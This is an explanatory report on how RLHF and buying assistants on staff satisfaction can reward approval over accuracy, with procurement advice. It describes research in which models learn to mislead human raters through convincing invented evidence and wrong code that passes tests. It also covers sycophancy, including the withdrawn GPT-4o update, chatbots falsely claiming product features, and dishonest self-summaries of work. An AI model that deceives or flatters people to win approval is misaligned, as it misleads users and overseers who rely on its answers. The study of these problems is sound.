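The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. It gives each answer a score. In the most common version, if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that people choose the first is 1 / (1 + e^-(a - b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

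Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage, so the assistant can train on far more of them than people could rate.

None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. Accuracy affects the result only if the people comparing the answers can recognise it. Suppose they compare two summaries of the supplier contract, one that correctly gives the notice period as 90 days and one that gives it as 30 days but reads better. If 30% of the raters notice the mistake and choose the accurate summary, and everyone else chooses the more readable one, the wrong summary wins 70% of the comparisons. The reward model will learn to score it about 0.85 points higher.

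Training then amplifies the raters' preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × the gap in their scores), where β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. If the model wrote the two summaries equally often before training, it would write the wrong one 70% of the time afterwards with β at 1, and 93% of the time with β at 3. Training would favour the correct summary only if more than half the raters caught the mistake.

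### Approval rose and correctness did not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small, openly available models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. Every task had a known correct answer.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote short Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

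The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and the other from people's judgments of argued answers like those in the task. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests from a much larger set. This resembled what the raters did, since the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

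| Task and source of the reward | Change in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In programming, the raters' overall error rate rose 14.4 points, from 31.3% to 45.7%, which almost exactly matches the increase in approval. Nearly all the extra approval must therefore have gone to incorrect programs.

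The raters were no less careful with the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on each one (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote. One wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. On the questions, both versions of the model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model might start an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing.

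As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the model only for being correct. Its accuracy went up, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less than with the other rewards. But approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training had rewarded the question-answering model for choosing the right answer but not for explaining it well, so raters were often unsure whether to believe it. If the researchers had judged their models by approval alone, they would have picked a less accurate one.

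The models in this experiment are now very old and were small even at the time. The raters also worked to tight deadlines on tasks that the models often got wrong, and the programming reward was deliberately crude. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any assistant on sale today. The experiment still shows that RLHF can raise approval without raising accuracy, even when nobody is trying to produce a misleading model.

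### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models do the same. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models.

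On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. The researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the rest. RLHF can therefore push a model towards or away from the truth, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher. In their test, a model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

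The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

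OpenAI then missed the problem in testing. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the update to a small group of users and compared their thumbs-up rates, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had just trained the model to attract. An organisation that evaluates an assistant by asking its staff whether they like it has the same problem.

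OpenAI's explanation is only partial. The company had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it called its assessment early. It also didn't publish any figures on whether the updated model made more factual errors. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a major product, but weaker evidence about their effect on accuracy.

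People also disagree about whether to use such ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks that including thumbs-up data in any form is risky. OpenAI thinks the data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both views are reasonable, because a thumbs-down is better evidence of an error than a thumbs-up is of a correct answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

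### Ratings given after the outcome is known

If the problem is that people rate an answer before they find out whether it was right, asking them later should help. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot had information on the features of three products, such as whether a television had an 8K screen, and the shopper could learn about them only by asking it.

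The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had learned whether the purchase met their needs. A language model played the shopper and gave the ratings for both. As training on the immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but the shopper's actual benefit fell. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution. The version trained on immediate ratings said that two of the three products had it, when neither did. The other version said truthfully that none of the three was listed with 8K.

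Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the finished chatbots. Each person had a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. The buyers then found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored the benefit as 1 for the cheapest suitable product, somewhat less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and -1 for an unsuitable purchase.

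| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two chatbots almost identical immediate ratings, although people who used the one trained on those ratings would on average have been better off buying nothing. Training on immediate ratings also seems to have made them less informative. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with how much people benefited when the chatbot was trained on ratings given after the outcome, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start to optimise for it.

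The chatbots here were small, and the study's design made their false claims almost impossible to catch because shoppers had no other source of information. The outcome also arrived within minutes. At work it can take much longer. If an assistant misstates the notice period in a contract, for example, the error might not surface until someone gives notice two years later. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having an AI model simulate the outcome, but a simulation can expose a wrong notice period only if it has access to the right one, so somebody would still have to check the summary against the contract.

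### Persuasive models and false claims

A developer could also train a model to change people's minds. This goal differs from pleasing them, but it also depends on how people react to an answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They recruited nearly 77,000 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and used a language model to check 466,769 of the AI's claims. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

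In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With openly available models, this made the conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

The drop was much larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had changed the training between the two but hasn't disclosed how, so we can't tell whether user approval had anything to do with it. (The March version came out about a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew.)

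False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Including more facts and evidence did help, but the conversations with the most claims also tended to have a higher share of false ones. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

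The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable. When the researchers trained models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion hardly changed. An office assistant isn't instructed to persuade anyone, so the exact figures don't apply to it. But raters often prefer longer answers, as the Search Arena votes suggested, and a model that learns to add supporting detail gives users more statements to check.

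### How developers protect accuracy

Human approval is only one part of how developers train a model. Software can test a program or check each step of a mathematical proof, and the developer can reward the model for passing. The reward then doesn't depend on whether anyone found the answer convincing. This should work much better than Wen and colleagues' two easy tests if the tests are thorough.

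Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty for agreeing with a false belief that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic, although they haven't tested it in training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites documentation of a training reward specifically for sycophancy that followed the GPT-4o withdrawal. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

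More capable models may also be less vulnerable. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, RLHF adds few wrong answers if the model almost never gave them before that training. In the earlier example, training raised the rate of wrong contract summaries from 50% to 70%. If the rate had started at 1%, the same training would have raised it to only about 2%.

These protections are strongest where correctness is easy to check. For summaries and much other office work, training has to rely more on the judgment of people or other AI models.

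### What tests of recent models show

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 and reports in the model's system card that hallucination and sycophancy are "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Replies that are too discouraging or moralising became slightly more common, which may be a side effect of reducing flattery.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to another Anthropic system card, reports a test of whether models summarise their own coding work honestly. It found that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. This matters for satisfaction ratings because a busy user may read only the summary. Progress on some other tests was smaller. For example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80% for honesty on questions with false premises, up from 76% for Opus 4.6, according to the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

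Independent researchers still find plenty of sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also tested its default assistant and its "objective" persona, which got lower satisfaction ratings, on factual questions. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the default assistant ended up with the correct answer 59.6% of the time and the objective persona 81.9%. Without that pressure, they did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, so the default assistant could have kept many more of its correct answers.

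The default assistant also gave more positive feedback on a piece of writing or mathematics when the user said they really liked it. This happened in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A manager who asks the assistant to review a proposal should probably not say they like it.

The study doesn't prove that people rated the objective persona lower because it was more accurate. Participants gave ratings after discussing policy questions, but the researchers measured accuracy on different tasks. The instructions also changed the persona's tone, not just its willingness to disagree.

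There is also evidence that users don't want endless flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which some participants consulted a normal chatbot before making a decision and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. The normal chatbot was already biased, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported what the person was inclined to do. But people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Similarly, the two sycophantic personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* did not score significantly higher than the default assistant.

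Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. They suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as users want, in which case training on approval would tend to keep sycophancy near its current level. The normal chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so a sycophantic assistant can still be worth consulting.

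None of these tests shows how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from training on approval. To find out, researchers would need to compare versions of a current model trained with and without approval data.

### When a vendor tunes on its customers' ratings

Many organisations buy their assistant from a vendor that builds on another company's model. The vendor may never run RLHF, but it writes the assistant's standing instructions, decides which documents the assistant can search and chooses the underlying model. It may also train the model further. It could adjust any of these to raise its customers' ratings.

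No vendor of a workplace assistant appears to have published how it uses those ratings or how that affected accuracy. The closest evidence is about shopping chatbots. Liang and colleagues write that "to our knowledge" companies train chatbots such as Amazon's Rufus on how satisfied customers are at the end of the conversation. This account comes from the researchers, not from Amazon.

There are reasons to expect the same effects when a vendor selects for approval as when a developer trains on it. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several answers shifts output toward whatever scores well, much as RLHF does. A vendor that tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the most thumbs-ups is also selecting for approval, though much more weakly, because it has only ten options.

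Customers may also be worse raters than the people a developer hires. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they often believe the mistake in the question. They haven't tested this, but workplace users who click thumbs-up are in that position. Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites.

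Some vendors try to make their assistants less agreeable. CellarTracker, an app for wine collectors, built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology to tell people whether they would like a particular wine. CGTN reports that the chatbot stayed positive even about wines the person was very unlikely to enjoy. The company spent six weeks getting it to give honest answers, partly by writing instructions that allowed it to say no. CellarTracker had a reason to do this, since its customers can judge the advice when they taste the wine.

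An organisation can ask its vendor whether staff ratings influence the product, and which accuracy tests a change must pass before release. If the vendor tunes the product on ratings, higher ratings after an update are poor evidence that the answers have become more accurate.

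## How buying on satisfaction could favour less accurate products

An organisation that tries five assistants and buys the one its staff like best is selecting for approval, even if none of the vendors has trained a model on user ratings. It may end up with a less accurate assistant, depending on how ratings and accuracy are related across the five products and on what the vendors did to make people like them.

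No published study appears to have linked the criteria organisations used to choose assistants to how accurate those assistants later proved. The argument that buying on satisfaction favours inaccurate products therefore rests on arithmetic, economic theory and a few experiments rather than on observation of the market.

### How organisations choose and renew

A purchase often starts with a vendor's demonstration. The organisation then runs a pilot, surveys the staff who took part and looks at how often they used the tool. If the organisation buys the tool, it will probably look at usage and satisfaction again when the contract comes up for renewal.

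*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 chief information officers for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. One executive said that for most tasks "all the models perform well enough now", so price mattered more. Many respondents said they had bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already loved it.

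These buyers also used public rankings to narrow their options, including LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' votes. A buyer who starts from that ranking and then asks staff which product they prefer has selected for user approval twice. But many buyers also ran their own tests on questions with agreed answers.

The survey gives no figure for how much satisfaction counts relative to accuracy. Its publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, is also not neutral, since it invests in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

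Buyers want evidence. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* describes them as "far less forgiving of claims without proof", and CFOtech US reports that 57% of organisations use industry analysts to find and shortlist suppliers. Gartner's *AI Adoption in Software Market* advises vendors to provide testimonials, user reviews and case studies, among other things, but a testimonial is a satisfaction rating from a customer the vendor picked.

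Many buyers would also struggle to judge better evidence. The trade body techUK held a workshop for buyers, vendors and lawyers in March 2026. According to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), buyers rarely ask for model cards, which describe how a model was trained and tested, largely because most procurement staff can't interpret them. Vendors also regularly switch on AI features in products customers already have, sometimes without their knowledge. Without a new purchase, customers have no obvious occasion to test accuracy.

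The US Office of Management and Budget sets stricter rules for federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires them to test vendors' systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must also let agencies keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter. Agencies must run these evaluations on their own data, which should resemble real use and be hidden from the vendor so that it can't tune its product to the test.

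OMB gives user feedback a smaller role, as a way to improve a system an agency has already bought. Its rules also cover renewals and encourage agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as a drop in performance.

However, the rules exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, but cover word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI. It isn't obvious whether they cover an assistant inside an office suite.

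A second set of rules, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), makes truthfulness a contract requirement for the language models that agencies buy. At a minimum, the vendor has to provide a usage policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way for users to send feedback. Agencies can ask for accuracy scores but don't have to, although model cards often include some. Agencies must also let their staff report untruthful outputs, but staff can report only the errors they notice.

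### What a buyer gains by picking the best-rated product

We can estimate how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing on ratings. Suppose the buyer compares k products, with ratings and accuracy both measured in standard deviations from the average product. Let r be the correlation between the two across products. If both follow a bell curve, a product rated z standard deviations above average will, on average, be r × z standard deviations above average in accuracy.

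The buyer picks the highest-rated of k products. If ratings are random draws from a standard bell curve, the highest of k is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.16 for five products. The expected accuracy of the best-rated product is then r × m standard deviations above average, compared with m if the buyer could pick the most accurate product directly.

| Products compared | Picking on accuracy | Picking on ratings, r = 0.6 | Picking on ratings, r = 0.2 | Picking on ratings, r = -0.2 |
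|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.34 | +0.11 | -0.11 |
| 5 | +1.16 | +0.70 | +0.23 | -0.23 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +0.92 | +0.31 | -0.31 |

Suppose the average assistant is 80% accurate, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A buyer who chooses at random from five products gets 80% on average. Choosing the best-rated one gives about 81% if the correlation between ratings and accuracy (r) is 0.2, and choosing the most accurate gives about 86%. In practice, the buyer has to estimate accuracy with a test, and the estimate is imprecise. With 100 test questions per product, choosing the top scorer gives 84% to 85% on average, still well above the 81% from choosing on ratings.

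At r = 0.2, the buyer therefore gets only a fifth of the possible improvement, which is still slightly better than choosing at random. Choosing by rating does worse than random only when r is negative, meaning that the products people like more tend to be less accurate. In that case, a longer shortlist tends to lead to a less accurate choice, because the winner is likely to have an even higher rating.

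We don't know what r is for workplace assistants. The weak correlations researchers have found are across single answers, and the correlation across products can be very different. A single buyer can't estimate it either. If an organisation found a correlation of 0.2 across five products, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.8 to 0.9.

### How the correlation could become negative

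Accuracy and ratings are negatively correlated only if users notice a smaller share of the errors in less accurate products, as with the tool that made twice as many errors as its rival but drew fewer complaints. If users miss most errors but catch the same share in every product, say one in five, they still notice fewer errors in the more accurate products and should rate them slightly higher.

Adobe's engineers found that users can be satisfied with an assistant that makes frequent errors. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* reports that an early version of the company's assistant for a business data platform had an error rate of over 50%, but in surveys and regular feedback sessions, users didn't seem to have noticed that many errors. Feedback clicks were not much help, because users gave no feedback on 76% of interactions and one person gave about 30%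 of all the feedback. One early product can't show how ratings and accuracy are related across products, but a customer relying on those surveys would have had little idea of the error rate.

Refusals could also make ratings a worse guide to accuracy, because people rate them far below wrong answers. Two assistants might know the answers to the same 70 questions out of 100. On the other 30, one guesses and gets ten right, while the other declines to answer and gives a reason. Based on the average ratings that Nahar and colleagues found, the assistant that guesses would score about 3.6 out of 5 and the one that declines about 3.1.

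The better-rated assistant gave 20 wrong answers and the other gave none. The first was more accurate over all 100 questions (80% against 70%) but less accurate over the questions each one attempted (80% against 100%). Whether users' dislike of refusals leads buyers to a worse product therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. In a tax department, a wrong answer probably does much more harm.

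Shortlisting alone can create a negative correlation between ratings and accuracy. Suppose a market has equal numbers of four kinds of assistant: accurate and likeable, accurate but unlikeable, likeable but inaccurate, and neither. Ratings and accuracy are then unrelated. But products with neither quality will probably fail, or buyers will leave them off their shortlists. Among the rest, all the unlikeable products are accurate and only half of the likeable ones are, so the correlation is -0.5. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Real markets won't divide this evenly, but buyers do tend to drop products that are bad at everything before they ask staff to choose.

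The evidence on an assistant's manner is mixed. A buyer who ranked the four personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by user satisfaction would have put the objective one last. Conlon and Schwardmann gave people a choice, with real consequences, of whether to use the same chatbot for a later decision. They found weak evidence that people were less willing to return to the more sycophantic chatbot. Buyers who follow their users' preferences may therefore avoid the most flattering products as well as the most blunt.

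### What vendors are rewarded for

The correlation between ratings and accuracy isn't fixed, because vendors can change their products to win sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed a similar problem between employers and workers in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A worker has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A large bonus for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. If schools pay teachers for test scores, for example, teachers will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. This is one reason it may make sense for an employer to pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist.

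Suppose a vendor has ten engineers. Each can raise the product's satisfaction score by one point by working on tone and speed, but by only 0.2 points by working on accuracy, because users notice few of the accuracy improvements. If customers buy on satisfaction, the vendor should put all ten engineers on tone and speed. In practice, returns on tone and speed would diminish and the vendor would move some engineers to accuracy, but fewer than customers would want if they could see the errors.

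This effect can occur while ratings and accuracy are still positively correlated, and it makes products across the market less accurate than vendors could have made them. If some vendors pursue ratings harder than others, it can also make the correlation negative, because the vendors who pursue ratings hardest will have the best-liked products and will have neglected accuracy the most.

The way customers pay may add to the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that most of the executives preferred to pay for AI applications by usage rather than results, partly because they had no clear outcomes to measure and couldn't tell how much the AI had contributed. A vendor paid by usage earns as much from a wrong answer as from a correct one, at least until people stop using the product.

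ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service, argues in *Trust, not accuracy, is the real bottleneck in enterprise AI* (2026) that customers see a handover to a human as a failure. It recommends that the AI ask an employee for help with a specific decision and then carry on, and reports a 21% improvement in preventing handovers. This could be a good design, since a person still makes the difficult decision, but the 21% figure doesn't measure how many of the customers who stayed with the AI got the right answer.

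Vendors don't have to follow these incentives. Adobe's engineers write that satisfaction, engagement and retention are the ultimate measures of success, but they chose to work on correctness because they believed it would eventually improve all three. They treated answers that look right but are wrong as the most serious kind of error, and made the assistant decline questions outside its scope to reduce them. It then also declined some questions it should have answered, which frustrated users, so they let users override the refusal. Adobe made these changes even though early customers were enthusiastic, because it expected convincing errors to eventually destroy their trust.

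### How checking habits affect a vendor's best strategy

Vendors may also respond to which answers users check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, mathematically model a vendor that only wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised. The model's users don't reward agreement.

Suppose a user expects a repair to cost £100,000 and the assistant's evidence points to £140,000. A very reliable assistant might give its evidence 80% of the weight and answer £132,000. A less reliable one should give its weaker evidence only 50% and answer £120,000. The user doesn't know which kind they have, but a reliable assistant tends to give answers further from what the user expected. The less reliable assistant can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating. By Cheng and Reshidi's formula, it would do best to answer about £125,000 if users never checked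 and about £122,000 if they checked everything.

People are more likely to check an answer that surprises them. A check tends to hurt the weaker assistant, because its answers are usually further from the truth, so its vendor gains by avoiding checks. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the vendor does best to make the assistant sycophantic, moving at least some answers closer to what the user already believed.

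In the model, a vendor whose assistant is less reliable than advertised never does best by being completely honest, however users check its answers. But the model assumes that users know the vendor's strategy and reason perfectly about probabilities, and no one has tested whether vendors behave this way. It still makes sense for an organisation to check answers at random, including ones that nobody found surprising, because this removes the advantage of agreeing with users, though some incentive to exaggerate remains.

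### Models that compete for customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn to win an audience's approval. They had two small, openly available models write sales pitches for electronics. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between two pitches for the same product. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

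Another model, GPT-4o, checked the pitches against the original product descriptions. In one case, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
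| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but the increases were small. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside "a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing", but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The link between misrepresentation and sales is also unclear, because Qwen had the larger increases in misrepresentation but hardly won any more customers.

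Real people responded much like the simulated customers. They preferred the trained Llama model's text to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The same training had mixed effects on social media posts about news stories. When the training included the audience's thoughts, the share of posts containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama. Competition for approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but doesn't always. The experiment differs from office work because the audience chose once and never had to use the product afterwards.

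### Quality that buyers can't judge after use

In most markets, customers learn from experience. They can inspect a desk before they buy it and judge a restaurant after one meal. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for products and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *Contesting fake news* (2025) applies the idea to goods with "unobservable attributes that remain undetected even after consumption".

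An AI assistant is partly a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge some of its qualities even after using it. Staff can judge its speed and tone, and a programmer can see whether its code runs, but staff usually can't tell whether a summary of a contract left out an important clause. Someone could check by reading the contract, but that is expensive. How far an assistant is a credence good therefore depends on how much checking its buyer is willing to pay for.

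When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only what an average product is worth. A vendor that spends more on accuracy can't charge more for it, so it may cut that spending or leave the market. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good vendors leave. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could decide for themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems decide. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while the researchers set the bad ones' average accuracy at 15%. After each decision, participants learned whether it had been correct, then saw a new set of ten systems with the same number of bad ones.

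People who saw only the systems' names learned little from experience. They used AI too rarely when three of the ten systems were bad and too often when nine were. Others also saw an accuracy label for each system, though a third of the bad systems also had a high score. When six of the ten systems were bad, choosing only from those with a high score raised the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%. Participants used the labels well, and the benefit offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

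This experiment comes closest to an actual purchase, although participants weren't choosing on satisfaction. They also found out immediately whether each answer was right, which office workers rarely do. If people learned so little under those conditions, an organisation probably can't rely on its staff to discover an assistant's accuracy by using it. More encouragingly, the labels helped even though some were misleading. But even when Erlei and colleagues told people exactly which systems were good, people used those systems for only about 58% of decisions.

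### What could push the market back towards accuracy

Errors may surface over time, and customers may then leave. Some evidence supports this. S&P Global (2025) lists poor accuracy and user rejection among the main problems of organisations that struggle with generative AI. Supply Chain Dive reports that nearly half of enterprise buyers in one survey had switched software providers to get better AI features.

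But a vendor can improve its features without reducing errors, and it loses customers only over the errors they find and trace back to the assistant. Leaving has also become harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that companies are more reluctant to change models once they have written pages of instructions for a particular one. Customers' experience should therefore give vendors a strong reason to fix frequent, obvious errors but little reason to fix rare or hidden ones.

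Legal liability could make vendors care about hidden errors too. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses a standard model of a credence goods market, in which experts such as mechanics compete for customers. The model predicts that the combined income of experts and customers will be 24 units if experts have to solve the customer's problem, and 12 if they don't. But in the similar market of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), liable experts can still sell unnecessary treatment or overcharge.

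These models assume that someone can establish whether the expert solved the problem. With an AI assistant, the customer has to find the error and then show that the vendor was responsible, although the model's developer and the employee who used the answer may share the blame. The techUK workshop concluded that liability for AI "remains almost entirely unresolved". OMB tells US agencies to make the truthfulness requirements a condition of payment and allows them to end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. This puts agencies in a somewhat stronger position, but they still have to discover the violation.

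Large buyers can test products before they pay, and smaller ones may benefit. If a bank's tests force a vendor to improve its assistant, a ten-person firm that buys the same product gets the improvement at no extra cost. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the market will come to favour much less accurate products. The argument is weaker when the small firm's documents are very different from the bank's, or when the vendor stays out of public tests that would let other buyers compare its product. Large buyers may also test less than we would expect. *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026*, a survey of over 100 business leaders by Sierra Ventures, another investment firm, found that most teams had no systematic way to evaluate AI, particularly for specialised work.

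Satisfaction still matters, because an accurate assistant is no use if people won't open it. Suppose staff use a dull assistant that is 90% accurate for 20 of every 100 tasks, and a pleasant one that is 80% accurate for 70 of them. If a correct answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, the dull assistant saves 120 minutes overall and the pleasant one saves 140, so the organisation would be right to buy the one its staff prefer.

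If a wrong answer wastes an hour instead, the dull assistant still saves 60 minutes, but the pleasant one loses 280 minutes. Staff might rate both products the same as before, since much of that hour may be lost by a colleague or months later.

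## Testing products against known answers

An organisation choosing between the dull assistant and the pleasant one needs to know how often each is wrong and how serious the errors are. Staff ratings can't show either. The organisation can find out before buying by giving every shortlisted product the same questions and checking the responses against answers that specialists have already agreed on.

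Researchers have run tests like this on assistants for lawyers and doctors. The results are better evidence of accuracy than satisfaction ratings, but they depend heavily on where the questions came from and who marked the answers. In June 2026, two studies of the same medical assistant reached opposite conclusions.

### Building the test

The questions should come from real work. A buyer can draw them at random from the requests staff made during a pilot, or from old emails and helpdesk tickets, and remove confidential details. A random sample may contain few requests where a mistake would be serious, so it helps to add more of these and report their results separately. Some questions should have no answer in the organisation's documents, to test whether the assistant says it can't find one.

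Specialists then write the correct answers, or a scoring guide, before anyone sees the products' responses. Otherwise a fluent response can influence the standard used to judge it. For the supplier contract, the guide might require a response to include the 90-day notice period and the cap on liability, and state how serious each error or omission would be.

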